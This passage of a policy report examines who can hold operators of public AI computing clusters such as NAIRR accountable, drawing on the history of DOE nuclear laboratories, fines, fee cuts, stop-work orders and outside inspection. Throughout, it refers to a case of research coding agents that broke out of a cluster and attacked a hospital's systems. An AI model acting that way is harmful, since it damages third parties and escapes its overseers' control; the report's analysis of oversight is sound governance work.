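The Task Force had written of administering a contract, but NSF chose a cooperative agreement. NSF's power over safety therefore depends on the conditions it attached to the award. NSF said in advance that these would cover reporting, key staff and each side's responsibilities, so they could include a duty to report safety incidents.

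The clearest loss from the Task Force's plan is independent evaluation. The plan would have given an outside body $5 million a year to assess NAIRR and its operator, compared with the $7 million a year that NSF now pays the operator. NSF says only that it may fund an evaluator or form an advisory board. Until it does, the operator devises the measures of its own success, and NSF refines them. The examples NSF suggested to bidders were numbers of users, geographic reach, patents, start-ups and conference papers, none of which would have reflected the attack on the hospital.

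NSF did not keep the Task Force's ethics review. Its terms for the operations center do not require an ethics board, an ethical review of users' projects or a compulsory annual course. NSF has not given a reason. The change of president probably doesn't explain the decision, because the pilot's call had already left out ethics while Biden was in office. Politics could still seem relevant, since the Task Force had built its review around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden White House document, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office. A more likely explanation, though still a guess, is that reviewing hundreds of small projects takes time and staff, and the pilot's priority was to get researchers onto the machines.

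Some scrutiny still comes from outside NAIRR. American universities, for instance, have boards that review research on human subjects. But such a board would probably never have reviewed the coding agents in the hospital case, because the team was studying software and not people.

### What Congress might restore

NAIRR still has no governing law of its own, though the CREATE AI Act would provide one. The bill introduced in 2025 included a steering subcommittee under the White House science office (ExecutiveGov, 2025). By June 2026, the text before the House Science Committee had dropped the subcommittee and left oversight to NSF's director, who would coordinate with an existing interagency committee. The House committee approved the bill 29–0. LegiScan's bill tracker, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further action by early September 2026.

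The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would revive several of the Task Force's ideas. The operator would have to publish an annual report on NAIRR's performance and governance, and train new users in safety, ethics and how to use the machines. NSF's director would have to review NAIRR's resources for ethics, privacy, security and safety concerns. Giving this duty to the sponsor is better than giving it to an ethics board that the operator appoints, because Congress can hold the director accountable. However, the review covers computers, data and models, but not the projects that people run on them, so a cluster could pass and still be used to run AI agents that attack a hospital.

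A broader draft bill would also write NAIRR into law, this time with a steering subcommittee and permission to accept cash, services and property from companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The same bill would preempt state laws for three years, a much more contentious proposal that will not help its chances. For now, NSF sets the terms of the operator's accountability in its agreement and could tighten or loosen them without a vote in Congress.

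### Other governments' choices

The US Energy Department has put its largest computers for AI in national laboratories that are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). UT-Battelle, a company formed by the University of Tennessee and Battelle, runs Oak Ridge, and a University of Chicago company runs Argonne. In October 2025 the Department announced new AI machines with AMD at Oak Ridge and with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne, and argued that working with companies would get them built faster. Under the AMD deal, the companies supply the machines and capital, the laboratory houses them, and the two sides share the computing time. The laboratory is accountable to the Department through its management contract, but the obligations of a company that pays for the hardware and uses part of it come mainly from the partnership's terms.

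These laboratories are also central to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The mission puts the Energy Department in charge of connecting federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research. NSF has joined too, according to *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*, and a leader of the NAIRR operations center told Bruch that the center was aligned with the mission. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) urged NSF to work more with other agencies and with vendors. American public AI computing may well end up combining FFRDCs, universities and company machines.

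New York chose a consortium. The state launched Empire AI in 2024 with a group of public and private universities and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. It argued that no single university could afford machines on the scale that companies have. The members set up a nonprofit corporation to run Empire AI, and the computers are at the University at Buffalo. Because members contribute money alongside the state, they have a reason to watch how the corporation spends it. They also have a reason to avoid overly burdensome rules, since their own researchers are the main users.

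California has planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, before choosing an operator. Under SB 53, a 2025 state law on advanced AI, a panel including academics, labour representatives and ethics experts is to design the cluster, with a preference for placing it within the University of California. The law made this work conditional on funding from the legislature and set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the panel's report. The stated aim is AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", so the panel has a mandate to settle the safety arrangements before anybody buys the hardware. NSF may encourage more states to follow, since its regional hubs programme, announced in August 2026, supports partnerships that include state and local governments.

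Britain's AI Research Resource uses universities as hosts. The government pays for the machines, the University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, and the University of Cambridge runs Dawn. The programme is meant to give researchers and smaller companies computing they could not otherwise afford. Both universities were practical choices because they already ran supercomputers for outside scientists. Unlike the early NAIRR pilot, the British programme requires reviewers to consider ethics. Under the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, they weigh a project's ethical and responsible-research issues and the applicant's plans for managing them. The reviewers are themselves applicants, who score one another's proposals. The *AIRR DPR guidance* (2026) from UKRI, the country's main public research funder, tells reviewers that applicants will see their comments unedited.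 Applicants therefore get an explanation, but it comes from competitors who may know nothing about AI safety.

In 2018 the European Union created EuroHPC, a joint undertaking, which is a legal body through which the EU, national governments and industry groups fund and manage a program together. EuroHPC buys supercomputers and signs an agreement with a host site for each one. The host, usually a national computing center, runs the machine. Jülich in Germany runs JUPITER, and Cineca, an Italian consortium that includes dozens of universities, runs Leonardo. The governments pooled their money because no European country could match American and Chinese spending alone. EuroHPC has also paid for many of the AI Factories, which offer computing and support to start-ups and researchers. It is the nearest large equivalent to the Energy Department's model, since one public body can own the hardware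 while another organization employs the staff, but it has many funders. A host answers to EuroHPC for its share of the machine and to its own government for the rest, so both must agree on any safety rule they are both to enforce.

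## How have the national laboratories' operators been made to follow safety rules?

The US Energy Department's sites are the longest-running example of the arrangement that EuroHPC resembles. Since the 1940s the US government has relied on outside operators to handle plutonium, reactors and deadly viruses carefully. It has prosecuted, fined and dismissed operators, cut their fees and ordered them to stop work, mostly after the damage was done.

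### Operators with little to lose

During the Second World War the US Army built the atomic bomb largely through contracts. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory from 1943. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, because it did not want a reputation for profiting from war. The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the sites in January 1947 and kept the contractor model. The Energy Department inherited that model in 1977.

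The government had good reason to have contractors run the laboratories. They give it access to specialists it might not otherwise recruit, according to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020). The government decides what it wants and when, and the laboratory works out how to do it.

But the early contracts left operators with little to lose. The government owned the buildings and repaid the operators' costs, so taxpayers paid for most mistakes. Universities that took no profit had no profit to forfeit. Sponsors seldom looked for a replacement, and the University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006. Secrecy hid many failures from the public, and the Commission wrote and enforced most of the safety rules at its own sites.

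Universities had good reason to want this protection, since no sensible one would have agreed to handle plutonium for nothing if a single accident could wipe out its endowment. But protecting an operator from ruin can also remove the smaller losses that make it careful. Since the 1980s, Congress and the Department have tried to restore some of those losses.

### Criminal law at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. The aerospace company Rockwell International ran it for the Energy Department under the same kind of contract that the laboratories' operators had. In June 1989 FBI agents raided the plant, which another federal agency owned and supervised, to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

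In September 1989 Rockwell sued the government, alleging that its contract required it to break hazardous-waste laws. The company feared criminal charges for running the plant (Los Angeles Times, *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract*, 1989). Its argument was self-serving but not absurd, because a sponsor that sets production targets, approves the budget and owns the waste influences many of the decisions it may later want to punish.

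In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten counts and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Justice Department officials called it the second-largest environmental fine the federal government had collected. Environmentalists said the fine was smaller than the bonuses Rockwell had received for running the plant, according to Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville*.

No individual stood trial. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that by August 1991 the grand jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers and three from the Energy Department, but prosecutors had already been negotiating a plea bargain for nine months. A House subcommittee later complained that senior Justice Department officials "appeared to place little value on environmental crimes", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. Rockwell tried to undo the deal after the government joined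 a whistleblower's suit that accused the company of overbilling. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine* reported that a federal appeals court held Rockwell to its plea in 1997.

Prosecutors could act at Rocky Flats because Congress had already made it a crime to mishandle toxic waste, but they still took almost three years to get from the raid to a plea. The fine was probably not Rockwell's biggest loss, since EG&G took over the plant at the start of 1990. Rockwell's share of a 2016 settlement with the plant's neighbours was $244 million, although Courthouse News noted that nobody yet knew how much of the settlement the government would cover.

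### Fines, and the operators who escaped them

Until 1988 the Energy Department could not fine its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of that year, which also renewed the government's indemnity for nuclear accidents, allowed fines of up to $100,000 a day for each violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised the limit.

Congress exempted seven operators by name from paying fines: the University of Chicago, the University of California, Princeton University, the nonprofit Battelle, two university consortia, and AT&T, which ran Sandia National Laboratories without profit. Together they ran nine laboratories, including all three that designed nuclear weapons. The Department could still investigate them and publish its findings. The Act also told the Department to decide whether to cancel fines automatically for nonprofit educational institutions,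 and the Department chose to do so.

The argument for exempting nonprofit operators from fines was that a university running a laboratory as a public service would have to pay them out of money meant for something else, and might decide to give up the laboratory. But plutonium is just as dangerous when a nonprofit handles it, and an operator's tax status is a poor guide to how well it trains its technicians.

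The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended both the exemption and the automatic cancellation, but it capped the fines that nonprofits pay. A not-for-profit contractor's total fines may not exceed the fees it receives in one year under the contract under which the violation occurred. The U.S. Code treats a contractor as not-for-profit if none of its net earnings benefit a private person or a profit-making company. The new terms did not apply to violations under older contracts, so the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* had to define when a contract counts as new. The rules also had to specify which fees and which year count towards the cap.

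The cap matters most for operators with the lowest earnings. At the original rate of $100,000 a day, an operator that took 200 days to correct one violation could be fined up to $20 million before the cap.

| Hypothetical operator | Fee in the relevant year | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-making company | $60 million | $20 million |
| Nonprofit with a moderate fee | $5 million | $5 million |
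| Nonprofit with a token fee | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| University with no fee | $0 | $0 |

For a university that takes no fee, the cap has the same effect as the old exemption.

Cutting a nonprofit's fee as a penalty can also lower the cap on its fines. If the sponsor responds to an accident by cutting the fee from $5 million to $500,000, and then uses the same year to work out the cap, the largest possible fine falls by 90%. The Secretary of Energy may decide which one-year period counts, so the Department has some room to avoid this.

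A change of operator can also bring a site under the cap. The cap did not protect the firm that ran Los Alamos until 2018, because its owners included Bechtel, a construction company. The firm's successor, Triad, belongs to two universities and Battelle, so the cap probably protects it.

In 2019 Congress extended the fines to contractors that violate nuclear safety whistleblower protections, according to the U.S. Code. This was sensible because an employee may know about a violation long before the sponsor does.

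### Cutting the fee at Los Alamos

The Department more often puts pressure on operators through their fees. At Los Alamos, it reimbursed the costs of the operator, Los Alamos National Security (later replaced by Triad), and paid it a fee, part of it fixed and part dependent on a yearly evaluation. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, reported the results for 2008, a fairly ordinary year. The company received a fixed fee of $22.0 million, $41.5 million of the $51.3 million that depended on the evaluation, and a one-year contract extension (NNSA, 2008).

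On 14 February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico and released radiation. The laboratory had treated the waste using unapproved procedures. NNSA cut the operator's fee for the year to $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). It also refused the usual one-year extension and revoked one the operator had already earned. That left the contract due to end on 1 October 2017, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015), but the operator stayed until 2018.

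NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) gives the operator "Very Good" for nuclear weapons and other national security work, "Satisfactory" for science and for leadership, and "Unsatisfactory" for operations. Under the federal scale for award fees, "Very Good" earns 76% to 90% of the money available and "Unsatisfactory" earns nothing, so averaging the grades would have left the operator with a good part of its fee. NNSA could cut the fee much further because the contract had a category for a "first-degree" performance failure, which covered damage or clean-up costs above $2.5 million, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout*. Other sponsors could copy this kind of clause, which prevents good science from offsetting bad safety.

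Losing $57 million is serious for a company, but the laboratory spent roughly $2 billion a year, and the loss was small next to the harm. The repository stayed shut for almost three years, and the government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on recovery. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014), which campaigns on the laboratory's safety, pointed out that NNSA had also been lenient earlier, when it waived its own 80% threshold to give the same operator extra fee and a contract extension. Congress then required NNSA to report such waivers.

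Some people inside the system think annual award fees do more harm than good. *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts* (Leone, 2022) describes the findings of a six-member panel that drew on about 250 interviews. The panel argued that the fees push a laboratory's leaders and corporate board to score well on each year's milestones at the expense of longer-term national security work. It recommended dropping the fees, running the sites as federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as far as possible, and offering five-year contracts with five-year extensions for good performance. It conceded that the fees had attracted more bidders. NNSA's head said at the time that she had not decided whether to adopt any of the recommendations.

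The panel was mainly concerned with getting weapons work done, but its argument also applies to safety. An operator whose income depends on this year's score has a reason to postpone routine maintenance and keep quiet about near misses. Los Alamos lost 90% of the fee even though it had itself disclosed major failures in its handling of waste. The penalty was fair given the damage, but it may have discouraged other operators from disclosing failures. Abolishing the fee would leave the sponsor with few penalties between a reprimand and dismissal. A better compromise would be to pay a steady fee, put it at risk only for serious failures, and reduce the penalty when the operator discloses a failure promptly.

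### Dismissing a consortium at Brookhaven

Associated Universities, a nonprofit founded by nine universities, had run Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island since 1947. In January 1997 laboratory staff found tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in groundwater near a research reactor. Some later samples contained 32 times the drinking-water limit. The tritium came from the reactor's spent-fuel pool, which had no protective liner. According to GAO's *Information on the Tritium Leak and Contractor Dismissal* (1997), the pool was losing six to nine gallons a day and may have leaked for 12 years.

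Environmental experts thought the tritium posed little threat to the public, because it would decay before it reached the laboratory's boundary in harmful amounts. Long Island's residents were angry anyway, since 1.3 million people in the county depended on the aquifer and the laboratory had broken a promise to install monitoring wells by the reactor. An engineer had proposed the wells in 1994, at a cost of $15,000 to $30,000, but a team of laboratory and Energy Department officials gave the idea low priority. Later that year staff promised the county health department that they would install the wells, but senior managers did not know about the promise, and nobody drilled them until 1996. Three of the laboratory's divisions could have paid for the wells, but the reactor division thought the safety division should.

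The Department supervised the laboratory little better. It carried out 48 environment, safety and health evaluations there in three years, but its on-site office never checked whether the laboratory was meeting the county's requirements. Environment, safety and health made up only 7.5% of the evaluation criteria in the 1996 contract. The Department had rated the operator "Good" or "Excellent" in these areas in earlier years.

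On 1 May 1997 Energy Secretary Federico Peña announced that he was ending Associated Universities' contract. The Department had never before ended a contract on its own initiative in such circumstances, according to Government Executive's *DOE Cancels Lab Contract* (1997). Its lawyers had outlined three main options: hold a new competition before the contract expired in 1999, end the contract, or supervise the operator much more closely. They did not list a nuclear safety fine, which the Department could not have collected because Associated Universities was one of the seven exempt operators.

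Because it had given the operator good ratings, the Department ended the contract for the government's convenience rather than for cause, to avoid a legal fight over whether the operator had performed badly. Two weeks later it overrode the operator's self-assessment for 1996 and rated its operations "marginal". The president of Associated Universities protested that the Department had approved its interim management team three days before the dismissal. The complaint has some force, since the Department punished the operator for conduct it had been rating as good.

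The replacement went smoothly. In November the Department awarded a five-year, $2 billion contract to a partnership led by Battelle and the research foundation of New York's state university, acting for its Stony Brook campus, according to AIP's *Developments at Brookhaven National Laboratory* (1997). The Department expected almost all of the laboratory's 3,200 employees to keep working without a break.

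Associated Universities survived too. It also managed the National Radio Astronomy Observatory for the National Science Foundation (NSF) (Physics Today, 1997), and still does. The dismissal probably worried other operators more than it hurt Associated Universities. Bond wrote in a history of the crisis that it changed the Department's contracts for managing its laboratories. GAO called the Department's planned reforms promising, but pointed out that firing a contractor did not by itself fix the Department's unclear lines of responsibility.

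Peña said he had acted because environmental monitoring was lax and the community had lost trust in the laboratory's managers. Loss of trust is a weak basis for a safety system, because a technical failure of the same size might well have had no consequences for the operator if the neighbours had been less organised or if only experts could have understood the failure.

### Stopping the work at Fort Detrick

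A sponsor can also order an operator to stop work. The standard federal contract clause lets the government halt work for up to 90 days, after which it must cancel the order, terminate the work or agree on a longer pause with the contractor. The government does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule, but it may have to pay the costs of the interruption.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), owns a laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, that studies viruses such as Ebola at the highest level of biological containment. According to NIAID's *Strategic Plan 2024–2027*, the government generally sets the scientific agenda and a contractor carries out the work. On 29 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, halted all research there.

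In *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025), an anonymous official said the halt came after a researcher poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment following a personal quarrel. The official said the researcher no longer had a job, and blamed the laboratory's director for not reporting the incident to superiors immediately. The department put the director on leave. Its spokesman said it acted as soon as it found out, but the incident dated from 10 March, seven weeks before the halt. The department could not use its power to stop work until somebody told it about the problem.

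The department then explained little about how the halt would end. In June 2025 Maryland's congressional delegation asked what it had told local officials and the surrounding community, as Baltimore Fishbowl (2025) reported. In March 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026) and two other members of Congress from Maryland were still asking when the department had lifted the order, what the FBI had found, whether any safety procedures had changed, and what had happened to the laboratory's 168 staff and its research animals. NIH had moved the laboratory to a different division, and the institute was reportedly giving less priority to biodefence. Outsiders therefore had trouble telling how much of the long interruption was due to safety and how much to a change in research policy.

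Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the operator faced consequences, but the sponsor was under little pressure to explain its own conduct. A stop-work power needs its own rules on who must hear about an order, how soon the sponsor must give reasons, and what the operator must do to reopen.

### When the agency runs the site itself

Fort Detrick also has a laboratory that the Army runs itself. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency that regulates work on the most dangerous pathogens, ordered the laboratory to stop that work. CDC inspectors concluded that the laboratory had "systematically failed" to carry out containment procedures that matched the risks, according to Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020). In one incident, while somebody moved a large amount of biohazardous waste, a researcher propped open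 a door to a room that should have stayed sealed. Williams's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* reported that, according to the Army's spokesperson, no disease-causing material had been found outside authorised areas. The CDC allowed part of the work to resume by the end of March 2020.

The CDC could stop the work because it did not answer to the Army. The Army could discipline staff or replace the commander, but it had no outside operator to dismiss or fee to cut, and fining itself would have been meaningless.

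Federal agencies can fine each other's facilities, but the fines are weak. In December 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency announced a $47,500 penalty for toxic waste violations at Rocky Flats. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste* called it the largest civil sanction yet imposed on a federal facility. Rockwell agreed to pay but insisted that the money was neither a fine nor a civil penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toxic Case Costs Rockwell $47,500* (1988).

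Withholding an agency laboratory's budget hurts much more than withholding an operator's fee. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) reported that by March 2020 the Defense Department was holding back about 71% of the $104 million meant for two Army laboratories. That is about $74 million, more than Los Alamos's operator lost in 2014. The department acted out of concern about financial stewardship, but a sponsor could do the same over safety. However, the withheld money would otherwise have paid for the work, and perhaps for the people who keep it safe. An operator can lose its fee without the laboratory losing any safety officers, which is the best argument for paying operators a fee.

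### Which levers carry over to AI computing

Even at the national laboratories, no US statute sets safety rules for public AI computing comparable to those for nuclear material or dangerous pathogens. The Energy Department can fine its contractors over nuclear safety, and separate provisions cover workers' safety and classified information. Those powers would usually not apply if a researcher's AI agents broke out of a computer at Oak Ridge and damaged a hospital's systems.

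Criminal law wouldn't help much in the hospital case. The main federal computer-crime statute targets people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly, and the research team intended no break-in. Failing to keep logs for a few days, or reporting an incident late, is not normally a crime. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a user who deliberately released an agent, but prosecuting the user would do little to make the operator more careful.

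Civil fines would need an act of Congress. A sponsor could try to write its own fines into an agreement, but American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual sum that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A safer option is to offer a fee that the operator earns by meeting safety conditions. But organisations that receive federal assistance, which includes cooperative agreements, normally may not profit from it, and NSF uses a cooperative agreement for NAIRR's operator. If Congress copied the 2005 cap for AI, an operator with no fee could not be fined.

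A sponsor could instead use a contract with a fee that it could cut after a serious failure. NAIRR's operator receives about $7 million a year, so a 3% fee would be $210,000. That would be trivial compared with a hospital's repair bill, but it might matter to a university center with little other discretionary money. The operator would also need a clear definition of a serious failure, like the one at Los Alamos. Cutting the operating grant would be a poor substitute, because the operator might respond by cutting its security team.

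Dismissing a university operator would be harder than dismissing a national laboratory's operator, even if the government owned the machines, because the engineers might prefer to stay on campus rather than work for a new operator. NSF's 24-month review of the NAIRR operator is a better time than a crisis to consider replacing it, provided that the reviewers look at safety. At Brookhaven, years of generous grades made it harder for the Department to dismiss the operator for cause, which suggests that sponsors should be honest in their routine evaluations.

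Stop-work orders are the easiest enforcement tool to adopt. They need no statute if the agreement allows them, and they suit computing better than biology. An operator can suspend one team's account in minutes without interrupting other teams, whereas a virus laboratory must still feed its animals and guard its freezers during a shutdown. In the hospital case, the operator could have cut off the agents immediately, but it learned of the attack four days after the team did. A sponsor that wants to use stop-work orders therefore also needs to require live monitoring, at least for projects that run autonomous agents.

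All of these measures depend on showing that someone broke a rule. For AI computing, the sponsor has to write those rules itself, and the nuclear sites show that a sponsor can write too many. The National Academies found that the weapons sites were still recovering from a drive in the early 1990s that put compliance ahead of the mission, damaged morale and encouraged staff to avoid risks rather than manage them. A 2019 review listed 91 burdensome requirements at the sites, including 33 on security and 14 on safety, and the Department and NNSA were the source of 72% of the total. A public AI facility could avoid some of these problems by reserving its strictest conditions, such as isolation from the internet and full logging, for projects that could do serious harm, and applying lighter rules to work such as weather simulation.

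## Who outside the sponsor can inspect a facility and see its records?

A sponsor that has spent years approving an operator's work has good reason not to find fault with it, as the Energy Department's generous grades at Brookhaven showed. Safety accountability therefore needs someone outside the sponsor who can enter the site, read the records and publish what they find. The United States has argued for more than fifty years over who should have that role at its nuclear sites, but it has barely begun to debate the question for AI.

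### Separating the promoter from the regulator

A 1954 law told the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, both to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and to license those stations and keep them safe. These jobs conflicted, and critics thought the Commission was too lenient with an industry it was trying to create. At hearings in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories said they doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as well as the Commission assumed.

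The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission and gave the licensing of civilian reactors and materials to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and weapons production went to a separate agency, which the Energy Department soon absorbed. The split ended the conflict of interest over power stations but not over the government's own sites, where NRC received very little authority. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002), the Department was the only federal agency whose facilities were essentially exempt from regulation by both NRC and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety.

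The weapons laboratories had no outside nuclear inspector until 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that the Department of Energy would put safety ahead of production. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Board has about 110 staff, oversees roughly 100 facilities at 10 sites, and stations technical staff, including resident inspectors, at five of those sites.

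The Board publishes formal recommendations, which the Energy Secretary must answer in writing but can reject. It cannot write regulations, impose fines or order a site to stop work. In January 2024, it recommended changes after finding that Los Alamos had not analysed certain transport accidents, such as a vehicle with radioactive cargo crashing off a cliff. The Department rejected a 2019 recommendation about tritium facilities at Savannah River, a weapons site in South Carolina, and the Board asked for a yearly progress report instead.

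### The outside regulator that never arrived

In 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the Department would seek outside regulation of its workers' safety. By 1996 the Department had endorsed a ten-year plan to stop regulating its own nuclear safety as well. Her successor, Federico Peña, was more cautious and ordered a two-year pilot instead. In the pilot, NRC and OSHA inspected parts of the Berkeley and Oak Ridge laboratories as though they had legal authority there, and NRC did the same at Savannah River.

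Both regulators concluded that the idea would work. NRC told Congress in 1999 that the pilot sites would need few changes and that the Department's cost estimates were much too high. Bill Richardson, the next Secretary, dropped the plan that year anyway, citing cost and uncertainty about the rules. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) reported that his decision conflicted with the results of the Department's own pilot and that each of the last three Secretaries had changed the Department's position.

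Richardson's worry about cost had some basis. GAO's 1998 report *Department of Energy* had warned that the three pilot sites contained no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated facilities, the places where outside regulation would be hardest. NRC feared that the extra work would distract it from civilian reactors at a time when its staff was the smallest in 20 years.

Neither point is a reason to have kept the easy sites exempt. When Congress revived the idea of outside regulation for only the Department's ten science laboratories, NRC estimated its running costs at $4.5 million a year and OSHA estimated $2.1 million. Six of the laboratories would each have needed about a fifth of one NRC employee's time. GAO found that the directors of laboratories with nearly 90% of the ten laboratories' combined budget supported outside regulation if the Department reduced its own supervision.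 The directors stood to benefit, since they expected to need up to 30% fewer safety staff. The Department missed its May 2002 deadline for a plan, and it still regulates itself.

### A safety board with one member

By law, the Board has five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and needs three for a quorum. It last had all five in 2017. It lost its quorum in October 2023, regained it in July 2024, and lost it again in January 2025. When the acting chairman's term ended in October 2025, Patricia Lee became the only member, with a term that ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Under the Board's statute, after a year without a quorum it can offer only non-binding advice. It can no longer hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer.

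According to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, President Trump had announced no nominees to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board by the summer of 2026, even though the White House requested $45 million for the Board for 2027, more than Congress had given it for 2026.

The Board also lost much of its access. As recently as 1 July 2025, it told Congress that it had no refusals to report (DNFSB, 2025). In March 2026 two Energy Department officials instructed field offices to escalate any request that might fall outside the Board's authority and to withhold drafts and internal deliberations. They stressed that the Board was an advisory agency and that the Secretary kept all decisions "as owner and operator". *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, which one of them, Greg Sosson, presented the following month, included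 the law's description of the Secretary as both operator and regulator of these facilities.

In an April letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) replied that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board, not the Department, considers necessary. The Department tried a similar restriction in 2018, and Congress responded by tightening the law. By July, DNFSB (2026) reported eight outright refusals in six months and the worst access problems in its history. The Board could not review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. The Savannah River progress report was also overdue.

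The Department can reasonably argue that the Board's remit is limited, since the statute excludes the safety of nuclear weapons themselves. But the same provision entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its other work, and Congress had already settled the question of drafts. The Board responded to a refusal by writing to Congress. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported in late November that the Board still lacked unredacted reports, schedules of hazardous work and databases from the Nevada test site.

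Outsiders also lost information when the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it discussed with the Department what was too sensitive to publish. In August 2026, the Department revised 46 of its operating directives and cancelled four others under an initiative called Project Velocity. Its sites had long complained of burdensome rules, so some cuts were overdue. But the Board, the only independent body with a legal duty to check nuclear safety there, had not seen a large number of the drafts.

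### What the public can see under each form

Members of the public can request records without having the authority to inspect a facility. Suppose a journalist asks for the cluster's logs and incident reports to find out why nobody noticed the coding agents attacking the hospital. The journalist's chances of getting them depend heavily on what kind of organization runs the cluster.

If a federal agency runs the cluster, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request its records and sue over a refusal. The agency may withhold classified information, trade secrets and much of its internal advice, but it must give a legal reason for whatever it withholds. It may take months to respond.

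The Act is much weaker against private operators. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a large diabetes study that university researchers ran with federal grants. The findings were disputed, and the Food and Drug Administration was relying on them to propose new drug warnings. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records because the government had never obtained them, even though it had a right to. It also ruled that funding and supervising researchers does not make them an agency. A sponsor can therefore keep an operator's records from the public by not collecting them.

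Congress narrowed the gap in public access in 1998, but the rules that followed cover only research data behind published findings that an agency used in making a legally binding decision. Security logs would almost never qualify. Contracts can open more records to the public. The Energy Department's agreements with its laboratories' operators usually make most records government property, and the Department's rules let the public request those records even when the contractor holds them. A sponsor could write the same ownership clause into an agreement for an AI cluster.

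A nonprofit operator must publish its yearly tax return, Form 990. The return gives its income, spending and senior staff's pay, and shows whether it has a written whistleblower policy, but not whether anyone read the facility's logs.

Public universities are more open, because state public-records laws generally apply to them. The two centres that run NAIRR's operations belong to public universities in California and Texas, so a journalist could ask them directly for records that NSF never collected. Both states protect records from disclosure if they would expose weaknesses in computer systems, and some other states answer requests only from their own residents. Britain's Freedom of Information Act also covers most universities, including Bristol and Cambridge.

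| Operator | What anyone can request | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Its records, under federal law | Classified information, trade secrets, internal advice |
| Contractor at an Energy Department laboratory | Records that the contract makes government property | The contractor's own records, and whatever an agency could withhold |
| Nonprofit or private university | Copies that the sponsor holds; tax returns | Logs and incident reports that the sponsor never collected |
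| Public university | Its records, under state law | Records that would expose weaknesses in its computers |
| Corporation formed by several universities | Tax returns; its records only if state law treats it as a public body | Much the same as for a nonprofit |

### Auditors and whistleblowers

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general who can audit programmes, investigate misconduct and subpoena documents from contractors and grantees. GAO, which works for Congress, has similar rights to records. The government-wide rules for federal awards let both see a recipient's records relating to its award, so either could examine the logs at San Diego that a journalist might not get from NSF.

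In practice, auditors spend most of their time on money and management. They can recommend changes but not order them. The President can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Energy Department's. The Department had only an acting inspector general in November 2026, when a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) requested an investigation of Project Velocity, including whether contractors had drafted any of the changes.

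Inspectors often depend on staff to tell them where to look. One Board investigation at Pantex began with workers' allegations about quality checks on safety components, and it identified 19 possible improvements. Federal employees who report a serious danger can challenge retaliation, but the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, had no quorum from 2017 to 2022.

A separate law protects employees of federal contractors and grantees, including staff at a nonprofit or university operator, but only if they report to certain people, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials overseeing the award, or the employer's own investigators. A system administrator who saw the agents at work and called the hospital first would probably not be covered, even though that call would have done the most good. An unpaid student on the research team would not be covered,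 whoever they told.

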